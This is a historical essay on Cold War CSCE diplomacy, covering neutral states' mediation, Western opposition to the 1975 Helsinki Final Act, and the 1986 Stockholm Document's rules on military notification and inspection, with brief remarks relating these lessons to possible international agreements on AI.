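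The European Community rejected the Finnish text. A Turkish diplomat reported from Geneva on 28 June that its members thought the move premature, and that Finland's failure to consult them had probably played a part. He assumed that the Finns were acting under Moscow's influence. The two superpowers were in fact colluding, and the Department of State's index to its records of the conference shows that other Europeans suspected this.

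At the end of July, the neutral and non-aligned states jointly offered the package that both sides accepted. It placed the language on domestic laws under the principle of sovereign equality and balanced it with a promise about international obligations. Neither element was entirely new. On 22 June, the Department of State (1974) had telegraphed its ambassador in Geneva to encourage the Soviets to let the Finnish paragraph move to sovereign equality. A few days later, the Turkish diplomat had written that the formula might work if it were subject to obligations under international law. The neutral and non-aligned states combined the two ideas and sponsored a text that the West Europeans would have refused if Moscow or Washington had proposed it.

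The package removed an obstacle, but negotiators still had to finish the basket. In August a Soviet envoy told the Austrians that the conference could be over within a few months. He also complained that they were pressing too hard on military measures and said there was a minimum and a maximum of what was possible. The Austrians proposed turning the minimum into the maximum. The Italian delegation noticed the first signs of a thaw only in October.

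### Belgrade, 1977 to 1978

In Belgrade the group was better organised than it had ever been in Geneva, and it achieved much less.

Diplomats met there in June 1977 to prepare the first review. Britain and the United States wanted separate agenda items for reviewing how states had kept their promises, for new proposals and for future meetings. The Soviet Union wanted a single item, copied word for word from the Final Act, so that the review of its record would merge into a general discussion of the future. The group tried to satisfy both sides by keeping the Final Act's wording but using dashes to split it into two paragraphs, one about the past and one about the future. The Soviet delegation rejected the dashes.

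The talks began to move at the end of June, when Austria circulated a paper proposing a working group for each basket. The Soviets privately told the Austrians that they could accept this. Gilde finds that for several weeks the group negotiated almost all the important compromises, but it lost the initiative again in late July. Spain, which then belonged to neither alliance, and direct deals between East and West settled the remaining issues.

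These agreements covered how to hold a meeting. At the main meeting, which opened in October, the superpowers had little interest in compromise. President Jimmy Carter had made human rights central to his foreign policy and had to show at home that he meant it. Dissidents in Eastern Europe were quoting the Final Act at their governments, and Soviet diplomats had come mainly to limit the damage. They refused any mention of humanitarian questions in the concluding document and got their way. The neutral and non-aligned states worked hard at drafts, but the meeting nearly failed and produced only a short text with little substance. Gilde argues that the group could neither broker compromises nor push through its own ideas unless both superpowers were broadly ready to make concessions. His explanation is hard to reject, because the methods and most of the people were the same as in Geneva.

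### Madrid, 1980 to 1983

Relations were worse by the time of the Madrid meeting, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but this time the two sides had something to trade. Both alliances wanted a later conference on military security, although they disagreed about its form, and Western governments would not agree to one without progress on human rights. Delegations put forward more than 80 proposals. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Réunion de Madrid dans le cadre des suites de la CSCE* (1981), they had written over 80 per cent of a final document by August 1981 but had not solved the essential problems, particularly disarmament.

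On 16 December 1981, eight neutral and non-aligned states tabled a complete draft. It ran to 33 pages, and a British minister told Parliament that delegates had already provisionally agreed on much of its language, as Hansard's *Madrid conference* records. The group was therefore partly compiling other people's work, and filling the gaps with its own guesses about what each side could accept.

The Polish government had imposed martial law three days earlier. Western foreign ministers came to Madrid in February to denounce it, and their delegations refused to discuss a concluding document. The participants then suspended the talks until November 1982. Britain still called the draft useful that month, in Hansard's *Security and co-operation in Europe*, and NATO governments proposed amendments to it.

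In March 1983 the neutral and non-aligned states produced a second draft. It provided for a meeting of experts on human rights, but not for the meeting on human contacts that the United States wanted. The group's heads of government also wrote to Western leaders. In *Heads of Government of non-aligned and neutral states message to MT*, held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, they warned the British prime minister that further delay would erode the aims of the CSCE. In her reply, which the foundation also holds, she said the text needed the improvements Western governments had proposed.

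On 17 June Spain's prime minister, as host, proposed the final compromise, which split the remaining differences evenly and added the experts' meeting on human contacts. Moscow had adamantly opposed that meeting, then unexpectedly accepted it. On 15 July every state but one agreed to a 38-page document. Spain had joined NATO the year before, so the successful broker belonged to one of the alliances. The neutral states' drafts had helped reduce the argument to a few points that one proposal could settle, but they could not change Moscow's position.

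### Malta's vetoes

The missing state was Malta, a member of the neutral and non-aligned group. Its prime minister, Dom Mintoff, had been using the veto since before the conference began. In June 1973, as the preparatory talks were ending, his delegation demanded that the Arab states of the Mediterranean be admitted. On the final day, the other states resolved this with wording vague enough to let the Arab states present their case without joining. Romanian diplomats persuaded Mintoff to accept it, using a formula the French had suggested weeks before.

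In 1975 Malta held up the Final Act over the Mediterranean. Other countries also cared about the region, but only Malta was willing to delay the agreement over it. An American briefing paper from that year, held in the Ford Library, lists Malta, Cyprus and Yugoslavia among the countries that asked the conference to consider the interests of non-participating states.

At Madrid, Malta demanded a special meeting on Mediterranean security. Most participants strongly opposed this because they expected the meeting to turn into an argument about the Middle East. Malta held out from 15 July until 6 September 1983, then abruptly accepted a Swedish text that dropped the meeting. In return, it could launch its own initiatives, but these would still need the agreement of all the others, so this was little more than any participant could already do.

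The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe reports a widespread belief that Malta gave way mainly because the other 34 states had decided to go ahead without it. They planned to hold the closing meeting of foreign ministers and to carry out the July text provisionally, which they could do even if Malta stopped the CSCE from adopting it. Malta's veto had been stronger in 1975, when the leaders were about to travel to Helsinki and the Final Act needed all 35 signatures. The other states could not have bypassed a superpower in this way, because an agreement on military openness would have been pointless without the Soviet Union.

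### Stockholm, 1984 to 1986

The conference on military measures opened in Stockholm four months after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. Lundin was a junior diplomat working on disarmament at the Swedish foreign ministry in those years. In *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (2019), he recalls brainstorming sessions before the conference at which many veterans of Madrid were adamant that nothing significant would come of it.

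At first, delegations from the two alliances could barely talk to each other. Diplomats from Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland coordinated between them and helped the Soviet and American delegations meet. Yugoslavia, which had been one of the most active members of the neutral group, took little part. Lundin attributes this to a lack of interest in military openness, and wonders in hindsight whether it was an early warning. The neutral countries' armed forces also had misgivings, because the new rules might restrict their preparations for defence.

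The states disagreed mainly over what kind of measure to discuss. Western governments wanted steps that others could check, while the Soviet Union preferred declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. After more than a year of harsh confrontation, a procedural agreement in 1985 set the declarations aside. In 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's government in Moscow overruled its generals and accepted inspections on Soviet soil. Until then, the Soviet ambassador had instructions to muddle through and keep the conference going. The four neutral states had helped keep it working, so negotiations were still under way when his instructions changed.

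### Did the neutral states create the agreements?

Gilde gives the group much of the credit for the success of 1975 and calls its mediation sometimes decisive. The timing better supports a more sceptical view, that the group supplied the wording once Moscow and Washington were ready to agree. Kissinger and Gromyko had discussed the core of the July 1974 compromise before the group offered it, the breakthroughs at Madrid and Stockholm both followed decisions in Moscow, and at Belgrade, where neither superpower was ready, the drafts led nowhere.

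The superpowers' readiness was not enough either. In June 1974 they had a text they both liked and a neutral state willing to present it, but it failed because the West Europeans did not trust where it came from. Under the consensus rule, somebody had to find words that 33 other governments would also accept. The neutral states did this repeatedly, and they probably shortened the time between the superpowers being ready to agree and everyone agreeing, though nobody can say by how much. A country that hoped to broker between rivals over AI could expect the same limited kind of influence.

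The group did not last long after the division of Europe ended. Yugoslavia broke up in 1991 and 1992. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, and Malta and Cyprus followed in 2004, so most of the former go-betweens now helped agree a common Western position before meetings began. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024.

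## Why did many in the West oppose signing the Final Act?

Negotiators in Geneva finished the Final Act in late July 1975, leaving Western leaders little more than a week to defend it at home before they signed it. In the United States the defence went badly. *Jerry, Don't Go*, Snyder's history of the American opposition, reports that a sample of White House mail contained 558 letters against the agreement and 32 in favour. Letters are a poor measure of public opinion, since angry people write more often than contented ones and Baltic-American groups had been campaigning for months. But most editorial writers also opposed the agreement, as did prominent politicians in both parties.

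### The case against signing

Critics objected mainly that the West would be ratifying Soviet control of Eastern Europe, including the 1940 annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the United States had never recognised. In return, they said, the West would get promises it could not enforce.

On 23 July, the Wall Street Journal urged President Ford, "Jerry, don't go." Ronald Reagan, who had recently been governor of California, said Ford's trip put "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". George Ball, a senior State Department official under Kennedy and Johnson, called the agreement "a defeat for the West". He saw a difference between refraining from starting a world war over Prague and choosing to "drink toasts to the division of Europe". Senator Henry Jackson, a conservative Democrat, called the text "one-sided" and said a president ought sometimes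 to stay at home.

Two days earlier, as Morgan recounts, the New York Times had declared that the conference "should not have happened" and urged the government not to sign. In a June editorial, the paper had made the point about enforcement more carefully, arguing that Moscow would get its summit at once but the West would need years to find out how far, if at all, the Soviet Union was keeping its promises.

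Leaders of ten East European émigré organisations compared President Ford's trip to Helsinki to the Yalta conference of 1945, which many of their members blamed for leaving their countries to Stalin. Jewish groups worried about emigration from the Soviet Union. Much of the anger was about détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. Saigon had fallen in April 1975, talks on nuclear weapons had stalled, and people who thought Washington was conceding too much now had a document to attack.

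### Solzhenitsyn and the crowded schedule

Few voters would read sixty pages on frontiers and exit permits, but the story of Alexander Solzhenitsyn was easy to follow. The Soviet government had expelled the novelist in February 1974 over his writings about its prison camps. On 30 June 1975 he spoke at a trade union banquet in Washington. The unions had invited Ford, but his diplomatic advisers told him to stay away to avoid offending Moscow. Two conservative senators asked Ford to receive Solzhenitsyn, and he declined. His press secretary cited a crowded schedule that week, but reporters pointed out that the president had found time for the footballer Pelé.

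Some of Ford's staff thought it was a mistake for him not to meet Solzhenitsyn. One of them, Max Friedersdorf, wrote that if détente was too fragile to survive such a meeting, something else would end it. While the White House was reconsidering, Solzhenitsyn called Ford's position on Helsinki a "betrayal of Eastern Europe", and the White House dropped the idea of a meeting.

### Ford's defence

On 25 July, the day before he left for Europe, Ford met 16 leaders of ethnic organisations and seven members of Congress. He told them that the United States had never recognised the Soviet incorporation of the Baltic states and was not doing so now. He argued that Europe would be no worse off if the agreement failed, and that people in Eastern Europe would live better if even part of it succeeded.

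The Final Act's clauses on peaceful change and on occupied territory supported him.

Ford's visitors did not all agree, as the official record in *Helsinki Summit, July 20–August 8, 1975* shows. Aloysius Mazewski of the Polish National Alliance thought it would be a greater catastrophe if Ford stayed at home. Andras Pogany, who led an association of Hungarian freedom fighters, told the president that the trip disappointed them, "and we are Republicans". Lev Dobriansky, a Ukrainian-American leader, was delighted with Ford's statement and suggested he make a similar one at Andrews Air Force Base.

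Ford's prepared speech for Andrews the next day included the sentence about the Baltic states, and the press had advance copies. But Kissinger had seen the draft and considered the sentence an insult to Moscow. By his biographer's account, he told two colleagues that heads would roll. Ford left the sentence out, and reporters noticed, which revived the suspicion he had tried to calm the day before. Jackson said that either Brezhnev had intimidated the president or Kissinger had cajoled him.

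Kissinger dismissed the conference as "meaningless" and "a grandstand play to the left" when he briefed Ford on 15 August 1974, six days into the new presidency (White House, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1974). "We never wanted it but we went along with the Europeans," he said.

His briefing paper for the summit a year later was more favourable. It noted that the Soviets had not obtained legally binding frontiers, that Western rights in Berlin were intact, and that most of the declarations reflected the ideas of open societies. It also predicted that Ford would have trouble explaining all this. The Soviets had a simple message, that peace had arrived, and the occasion would make it more solemn. *Helsinki and Human Rights* (Richmond, 2014) compares the gathering to the Congress of Vienna in 1815. The West had to explain that the achievements were modest and that only time would prove their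 success.

The administration had made the Final Act harder to defend by playing down the talks. It had done so because it feared that Americans who thought the Cold War was over would stop supporting the troop presence in Europe, which one senator regularly proposed to cut. Officials also failed to convey one of their better arguments, that Moscow had already secured most of what it wanted in its treaties with West Germany. But people who accepted that argument could still ask why the president needed to go to Helsinki at all.

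Ford rejected Kissinger's advice on his Helsinki speech and had his writers strengthen it. He told the other leaders that history would judge the conference "not by the promises we make, but by the promises we keep". The Los Angeles Times thought it was probably his most impressive speech, but most editorial pages did not change their positions.

### Sceptics in Western Europe

The most visible opposition in Europe was in West Germany, according to Schaefer. The Christian Democrats, who had the support of about 45 per cent of the electorate, introduced a motion in parliament urging the government not to sign. Members returned from their holidays on 25 July and debated for ten hours.

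Werner Marx, who opened for the opposition, made more precise objections than most American critics. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenographischer Bericht* (1975), the record of the debate, records his complaint that the governments had used the same words for opposite things, which he said would cause new conflicts. He also thought Bonn had wasted its leverage by letting the conference finish while the Vienna talks on troop cuts were stuck. He expected Moscow to treat the 35 signatures as a substitute for a peace treaty. He asked whether a well-phrased sentence against the use of force would stop the Soviet Union from repeating what it had done in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

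Genscher replied for the government that every European state attending would, for the first time, sign a document accepting that frontiers could be changed peacefully. He argued that West Germany would never reach an agreement with communists if it waited until they meant the same things by the same words. He also warned that refusing to sign would isolate the country from its allies. The motion failed by 250 votes to 170.

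Hansard (1975) records that Britain's Conservatives chose the conference as the subject of an opposition debate on 15 July. On 26 July their new leader, Thatcher (1975), attacked détente in *Speech to Chelsea Conservative Association*. She pointed out that Soviet forces had grown throughout a decade of relaxed tension, and quoted Brezhnev's statement that peaceful co-existence did not mean relaxing the ideological struggle. "No flood of words emanating from a summit conference will mean anything," she said, unless the Soviet leaders acted differently. But she did not call on the government to refuse to sign. The Spectator's *Mrs. Thatcher and détente* (1975) welcomed the speech as a breath of common sense.

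In August, the prime minister, Harold Wilson, described the Final Act to Parliament as a "yardstick" for judging future behaviour. Thatcher asked what steps he expected the Soviet Union to take in the coming year. According to Hansard's *House of Commons Statement*, Wilson could already cite one result, a Polish agreement with West Germany that would let 120,000 people leave for Germany. This was a real benefit, but the two governments had been negotiating for months over it and over compensation for Poles, so the summit probably gave them a deadline more than a reason to agree. Wilson also claimed that the invasion of Czechoslovakia could not have happened if the Final Act had come first, and Conservative members jeered.

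### The 1976 election

Reagan challenged Ford for the Republican nomination and made the Final Act one of his main lines of attack. At the party's convention in August 1976, his supporters added a passage to the platform that praised Solzhenitsyn and warned that agreements such as the one signed in Helsinki must not take the hope of freedom from people who lacked it. Ford disliked the passage but accepted it to avoid a fight on the convention floor. He narrowly won the nomination and ran on a platform that criticised his own diplomacy.

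On 6 October Ford debated Jimmy Carter on television. A journalist suggested that the United States had in effect accepted Soviet dominance of Eastern Europe at Helsinki. Ford answered that the Vatican had signed too, and that the Pope would hardly have handed the region over. That was a reasonable reply, but he then said that there was "no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe" and never would be while he was president. When asked again, he denied that Poles or Romanians felt dominated. His government's position was that it did not accept Soviet domination, but under pressure he claimed that none existed. He spent most of the following week explaining himself.

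Ford lost the election by two percentage points. Snyder counts the controversy among the reasons for Ford's difficult nomination and his defeat. The economy and his pardon of Nixon also hurt him, and nobody can say how many votes he lost because of Helsinki.

Carter first attacked the Final Act as a concession to Moscow, but late in the campaign he said it might have been a good agreement at the beginning and that Ford had failed to enforce it.

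### Critics take up the text

Congress had by then created a body to press for enforcement. Millicent Fenwick, a Republican congresswoman from New Jersey, visited the Soviet Union in August 1975 and met dissidents and people denied exit visas. She then proposed a commission to monitor whether the signatories kept their promises. Kissinger's State Department opposed it, partly because it would mix legislators with executive-branch officials, but Ford signed the bill into law on 3 June 1976. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the US Helsinki Commission, began with twelve members of Congress and three officials. It gathered evidence of broken promises that American diplomats could raise at the review meetings.

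Reagan became president in 1981, while the Madrid review meeting was under way. He kept Carter's chief delegate, Max Kampelman, who continued to use the Final Act to challenge the Soviet Union over individual prisoners. Reagan had said of Ford's trip, "I'm against it," but he approved the Madrid document in 1983.

Thatcher's change of mind is the best documented. "I was a sceptic about the Helsinki Agreements," Thatcher (1990) told the Paris summit that November, three days before she announced her resignation. She conceded that "we underestimated the long-term effects", according to the official record reprinted in *The 1990 Paris Summit* (Yamamoto, 2016). She said the agreements had encouraged dissidents and had given Western governments standing to ask about matters that Moscow would otherwise have called internal. The summit was a celebration, which may have made her judgement more generous,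 but she had little reason to admit to a mistake she hadn't made.

### Which objections held up?

Critics who charged that the West had recognised Soviet conquests had misread the frontier clauses, though Ford's omission at Andrews made their reading more believable. The United States never recognised the annexation of the Baltic states, which regained their independence in 1991. Germany reunited in 1990 by peaceful agreement, as the Final Act allowed.

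The opponents were right that nobody could enforce the promises, and for some years this seemed decisive. In 1990 Thatcher still maintained that her early doubts had been justified. She recalled that more Soviet Jews had been able to emigrate, but that there had been few other significant results. People stayed in prisons and psychiatric hospitals for claiming basic rights, and Soviet troops went into Afghanistan.

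The critics wrongly concluded that an unenforceable promise was worthless. A few American newspapers had seen that it might still have some effect. In July 1975 the Los Angeles Times reported a feeling that the Soviet Union could not ignore the new code of conduct "without being called to account". That required people to keep complaining about violations, and politicians who had distrusted Moscow from the start were well suited to do so.

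Marx's complaint about troop cuts had some merit. Wilson had told Parliament that progress in Vienna would be a real test of the new spirit, and Helsinki failed that test. But waiting for the cuts would have meant having no Final Act. The fear that a summit would lull the West into disarming proved unfounded. In 1977 NATO's members agreed to aim to raise their defence spending by 3 per cent a year.

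### Paying first

Ford's difficulty was largely timing. He faced the critics in the summer of 1975, lost the election 15 months later and left office in January 1977, months before the main review meeting opened in Belgrade. He later called Helsinki "my finest hour", but many of his critics agreed too late to help his career. An American president who signed an agreement on AI with a rival could face the same problem, because the concessions would be visible at the start and compliance would take years to establish.

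Governments can reduce this opposition by involving likely opponents early. Snyder attributes some of the resistance in Congress to poor consultation. Ford's meeting with the émigré leaders won over some of them, but it took place only a week before the signing. The Helsinki Commission gave sceptics in Congress a lasting part in the process, but Ford did not approve it until ten months after he signed the Final Act.

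## What did the Stockholm Document require?

No government could be made to carry out the military measures of 1975, a weakness that critics saw in the whole Final Act. The *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, the part of the Final Act that deals with exercises, states that even the 21 days' notice of large manoeuvres "rests upon a voluntary basis". Governments could choose whether to announce smaller exercises, and they could give less notice of large ones arranged in a hurry. Each state could also decide whether to announce troop movements, which can frighten a neighbour more than an exercise does.

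Governments made some use of the measures. Hansard (1976) records that Britain and its allies had announced seven exercises by late January 1976. The Warsaw Pact was less forthcoming, and invited observers to fewer than half of the exercises it announced, according to a State Department answer in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), the record of a hearing in Washington. According to *The Stockholm Talks* (1983), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Soviet hosts gave Western observers defective binoculars and kept them in prepared stands to watch set-piece displays. Lundin recalls a joke that CBM, short for confidence-building measure, stood for "calorie building meals", because hosts fed the observers well and told them very little.

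In September 1981, during the crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union held an exercise called Zapad-81 with about 100,000 troops. Robert Barry, who later led the American delegation in Stockholm, told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that Moscow had given no notice of it. When the Americans protested, Soviet officials answered that the exercise had taken place outside the 250-kilometre strip of their territory that the Final Act covered.

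### The Madrid mandate

France proposed a stronger set of measures in 1978. *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, Kosaka's history based on British, French and American archives, describes a two-stage plan, with measures on openness first and cuts in conventional forces later. France's partners agreed only to the first stage. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, West European governments also valued the plan as a way to keep talking to the East and to show voters protesting against new American missiles that they took arms control seriously. Moscow hoped to use the conference to obstruct the deployment of those missiles, so it preferred vague terms of reference. The mandate that the Madrid meeting adopted in September 1983 mostly followed the French draft.

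The mandate set four tests for the measures. They had to be militarily significant, which ruled out friendly gestures. They had to be politically binding, so states could no longer treat them as voluntary. They had to include "adequate forms of verification which correspond to their content", which excluded promises that nobody could check. They also had to apply across Europe as far as the Urals, which added more than 1,000 kilometres of Soviet territory to the area covered.

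The delegates in Madrid agreed that the measures would cover ships and aircraft only when their activities affected security in Europe and formed part of a land activity that states had to announce. This clause later settled an argument about the American navy.

### From declarations to details

When the Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, it was the only East-West arms negotiation still running. The Soviet Union had walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles two months earlier, after West Germany's parliament accepted the deployment of American ones, and the talks on long-range missiles and troop cuts had stopped soon afterwards.

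Within a week NATO proposed six measures. States would exchange data on how they organised their forces and where they kept them, forecast their exercises every year, announce each one 45 days ahead, invite observers, accept inspections, and improve their communications. The Warsaw Pact mostly proposed declarations, including a treaty renouncing force, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and nuclear-free zones. These were unlikely to pass the Madrid tests, because an inspector cannot check what a government will do in a future war.

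The two sides got past this by linking issues again. In the spring of 1984 West European governments suggested discussing the Soviet idea of renouncing force if Moscow would discuss practical measures, and President Reagan took up the idea. Moscow did not accept working groups on that basis until December. In September 1985 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on an outline of the final text, which left out the nuclear pledges.

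Moscow got its declaration against the use of force, but Western delegates filled it with their own themes, including human rights and terrorism. Barry told the Commission that the West had managed to "steal the content". The participants also promised to refrain from force against any state, "irrespective of whether or not they maintain with that State relations of alliance", which again ruled out the Brezhnev Doctrine.

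The neutral states wanted a ceiling on the size and length of exercises. NATO refused because it held larger exercises than the other participants, as it needed to practise bringing American troops across the Atlantic. Warsaw Pact exercises did not usually involve 50,000 troops, so a ceiling at that level would have restricted NATO while hardly affecting the Warsaw Pact. The compromise allowed exercises of any size, provided that states announced the biggest ones far in advance.

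### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

Soviet commanders had a practical reason to oppose openness. Lundin quotes a story by Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet chief negotiator, about trying to persuade Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the general staff, that the measures would benefit the Soviet Union. Ogarkov unfolded a map of recent manoeuvres. Five black arrows ran from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary into West Germany, and hatching along the frontier marked where Soviet forces would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. Ogarkov said the army trained for attack and did not intend to wait for one as it had in 1941. Observers at such an exercise would have seen a rehearsal of the war plan. Grinevsky is the only witness to this conversation, but the logic is sound and helps explain why the military fought inspection so hard.

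By the spring of 1986, most delegates in Stockholm thought the chance of an agreement was no better than even. Britain and West Germany then drafted a compromise package that raised NATO's proposed threshold for announcing exercises from 6,000 troops to 10,000 and dropped the exchange of data on forces. The West German version would have strengthened the rules for observers instead of requiring inspection. The Americans were firmer, and Barry had told Congress that there would be no agreement without inspection. He thought people believed him after the United States blocked a text on human contacts at a meeting in Bern in May 1986. Kosaka finds that this veto also alarmed the West Germans and made them look harder for a compromise.

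Gorbachev settled the question before it became clear which Western position would have prevailed. On 26 June he took the unusual step of inviting Grinevsky to a Politburo meeting, where the ambassador argued for inspection and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor, argued against it. Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky, and at the end of August Akhromeyev himself had to go to Stockholm to announce the concession. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, he addressed the conference in civilian clothes and then put on his uniform for the press.

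Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the decision to three men. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West but had no detailed plan. Eduard Shevardnadze, who became foreign minister in July 1985 with no diplomatic experience, listened to his staff and gave negotiators more freedom. Grinevsky knew what would bring an agreement. Together they overcame the KGB and the general staff. Hotta concludes that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was not decisive, though it might have been expected to discredit Soviet secrecy.

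Moscow's new leader overruled his army to make the concession, but he also expected to gain from it. Moscow wanted the CSCE to take up conventional disarmament next, and an American delegate told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets knew they would not get this at the coming Vienna meeting unless Stockholm succeeded.

Moscow had earlier insisted on a permanent consultative body alongside any inspections. NATO's defence ministries disliked the idea because they thought it could hamper the alliance's response in a crisis. Some allies were willing to consider it only because it might make inspection easier for the Soviets to accept. Once Moscow had accepted inspection without it, nearly everyone lost interest. A state with suspicions about a neighbour could ask for clarification through its embassy or demand an inspection, but there was no standing body in which to discuss the matter until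 the Charter of Paris.

### The last three weeks

Akhromeyev offered two inspections a year on Soviet territory, and NATO wanted five. The sides also disagreed about whether to limit the number of inspections each state could request or the number it had to accept. A limit on requests would have favoured NATO, which had 16 members to the Warsaw Pact's seven. The East wanted a limit on how many each state had to accept, which would cap the total for the whole Pact. In the compromise, the West accepted the East's formula, and the limit was set at three instead of two.

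The choice of aircraft was harder to settle. The Soviets wanted inspectors to fly in Soviet planes, to prevent spying, while NATO feared that the host would supply defective ones, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. NATO suggested neutral aircraft with a navigator from each side. On 17 September, two days before the deadline, the New York Times reported that Washington was ready to give way. Barry called the leak damaging but doubted that it was why he failed to get neutral planes. West Germany supplied the final wording, which said that the inspecting and host states would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement". In practice, a host could refuse any aircraft but its own. To make that acceptable, the delegates gave inspectors control over the route, speed and altitude within the area, a continuous view of the ground, and the right to check the aircraft's navigation instruments.

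The negotiators agreed last on the thresholds for notifying other states of military activities. The Soviets had proposed 18,000 troops in early September, and NATO had proposed 6,000. Five ambassadors settled on 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.

### The rules

The measures came into force on 1 January 1987. The table compares them with those of 1975, using the text published by the U.S. Department of State.

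| Subject | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep | Everything west of the Urals |
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Land exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Amphibious landings and parachute drops to announce | Optional below 25,000 troops | At least 3,000 troops |
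| Transfers and concentrations of troops | No duty to announce | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | Optional, on the host's terms | Compulsory invitation to all participants from 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and drops |
| Calendar of the coming year's activities | None | Due by 15 November |
| Largest activities | No restriction | None above 40,000 troops unless in the calendar, and none above 75,000 unless also forecast a year before that |
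| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal |

The thresholds of 13,000 troops and 300 tanks applied only to forces organised as a division or as at least two brigades or regiments. Barry thought this made the rule easier to check, because outsiders could look at how a force was structured as well as how many soldiers it had. Support troops counted towards the total. The state where an exercise took place had to announce it, even if all the soldiers were foreign.

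Air activity alone did not require notice. If the host expected a land exercise to involve at least 200 flights by aircraft other than helicopters, it had to include the air forces in its notice.

The notice had to give the exercise's name, purpose, dates and level of command, the number of troops from each country, and the number and type of divisions. It also had to give the numbers of tanks, anti-tank missile launchers, heavy artillery and helicopters, and the area and dates of each phase. The Soviets would not agree to name the divisions, although Western governments had named them in their own notices since 1975.

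The notice required for large activities depended on their date, although states commonly speak of a year for those above 40,000 troops and two years for those above 75,000. A state had to send its calendar for 1989 by 15 November 1988, less than seven weeks before an exercise in early January but more than 13 months before one in late December. Forecasts of activities above 40,000 troops were due a year before the calendar. A government that suddenly wanted 80,000 soldiers in the field therefore had to wait at least 13 and a half months to comply. This was the nearest the document came to limiting what armies could do. In a crisis the rule could be more useful than the routine notices, since a sudden build-up of that size would be a breach whatever explanation the government gave.

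Any participant that doubted another's compliance with the rules could name an area and demand to inspect it. It had to give reasons, but the other state could not delay the inspection by disputing them. The inspection team had at most four members, who could split into two groups and bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. Officers of the host state went with them everywhere. Inspectors could not enter military installations, ships, vehicles or "sensitive points", though the host had to keep closed areas as few and as small as possible.

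No state could inspect the same country twice in a year, and a state that had accepted three inspections could refuse a fourth. An ally could therefore have protected a suspected state by carrying out one of the three inspections itself. The participants seem to have had this in mind when they agreed, in a statement attached to the document, not to use their alliances to get around the system.

### An exercise with 20,000 troops

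Suppose a government plans an exercise for 20,000 troops, organised in two divisions, to start on 12 September 1988. The exercise is too small to need a forecast in 1986, but the government has to announce it and invite observers.

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 15 November 1987 | The host sends the other 34 states its calendar for 1988. It lists the exercise with its purpose, area, length and expected number of troops, and a 14-day period in which it will start |
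| 1 August 1988 | Last day for the full notice, 42 days ahead. The host sends invitations and a programme for observers at the same time |
| 22 August | Last day for replies, if the invitations went out on 1 August. Each state may name two observers |
| 12 September | The exercise starts |
| From the moment 17,000 troops take part until the number last falls below that | The host briefs the observers daily, lends them equipment, drives them around the area and shows them the main combat units |

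If every state accepts, the host must feed and transport 68 foreign observers. Observers may bring their own binoculars with the host's approval. Delegates were still arguing over this right two weeks before the deadline.

Now suppose a neighbour's satellites show what look like 45,000 troops in the area. This would be a serious breach, because the host's calendar listed no activity above 40,000. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 14 September the neighbour demands an inspection and tells the other participants. The host must reply by 9 a.m. on Thursday and let the team into the country by 9 p.m. that day. If the inspectors reach the area at 6 a.m. on Friday, they have until 6 a.m. on Sunday to inspect it from the ground, the air or both. Their government then sends its report to all the participants.

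Congress worried about the 36 hours before inspectors could enter, and asked Barry how quickly Soviet troops could move into Budapest or Warsaw. He replied that, judging by Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1980-81, a major operation would take well over 36 hours to prepare. He expected inspection to help deter such operations but not to prevent them.

### What the rules left out

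The most obvious gap concerned alerts. When commanders called out troops without warning them, the government could wait until the activity began to announce it, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. An attacker could describe the first three days of an invasion as an alert. Western governments had asked for this exception because NATO trained against surprise attack by calling surprise exercises. Early in the conference, Lundin had suggested letting states hold larger exercises if they announced them far in advance, but the West would not accept this without an exception for alerts. Another state could still demand an inspection during an alert, and its team might arrive within the 72 hours if it acted at once.

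A government could also avoid giving notice by keeping its exercises under the threshold. An exercise with 12,000 troops and 250 tanks needed no notice. Four such exercises held at the same time, with 48,000 troops in total, needed none either, provided each was a separate activity under its own commander. A neighbour that thought the four were one exercise could send inspectors, but they would have to prove that the headquarters were connected as well as count tanks. Higher thresholds would have made this loophole easier to exploit, while NATO's figure of 6,000 troops would have produced many more notices. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Western experts expected about 80 notices a year from the Warsaw Pact under the agreed rules, with perhaps 10 to 15 of the exercises large enough to require observers.

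The Stockholm Document did not cover troops in their barracks. NATO had wanted a yearly exchange of data on where units were and what they could do, so that governments would know what was normal and could then look for unusual activity. The major powers' intelligence services already had much of this information, so the lack of an exchange mattered more to smaller states without satellites.

Naval and air exercises held separately from land exercises needed no notice either. The Warsaw Pact had pressed to include them, but NATO answered that the Madrid mandate did not allow it. The United States was demanding openness about land forces, but it wanted its navy to be free to move unpredictably in the Mediterranean and the North Sea. In January 1986 Gorbachev dropped the demand to include naval exercises. Because the Soviet Union's strength lay in its land forces, it opened more of what mattered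 to its defence than the United States did.

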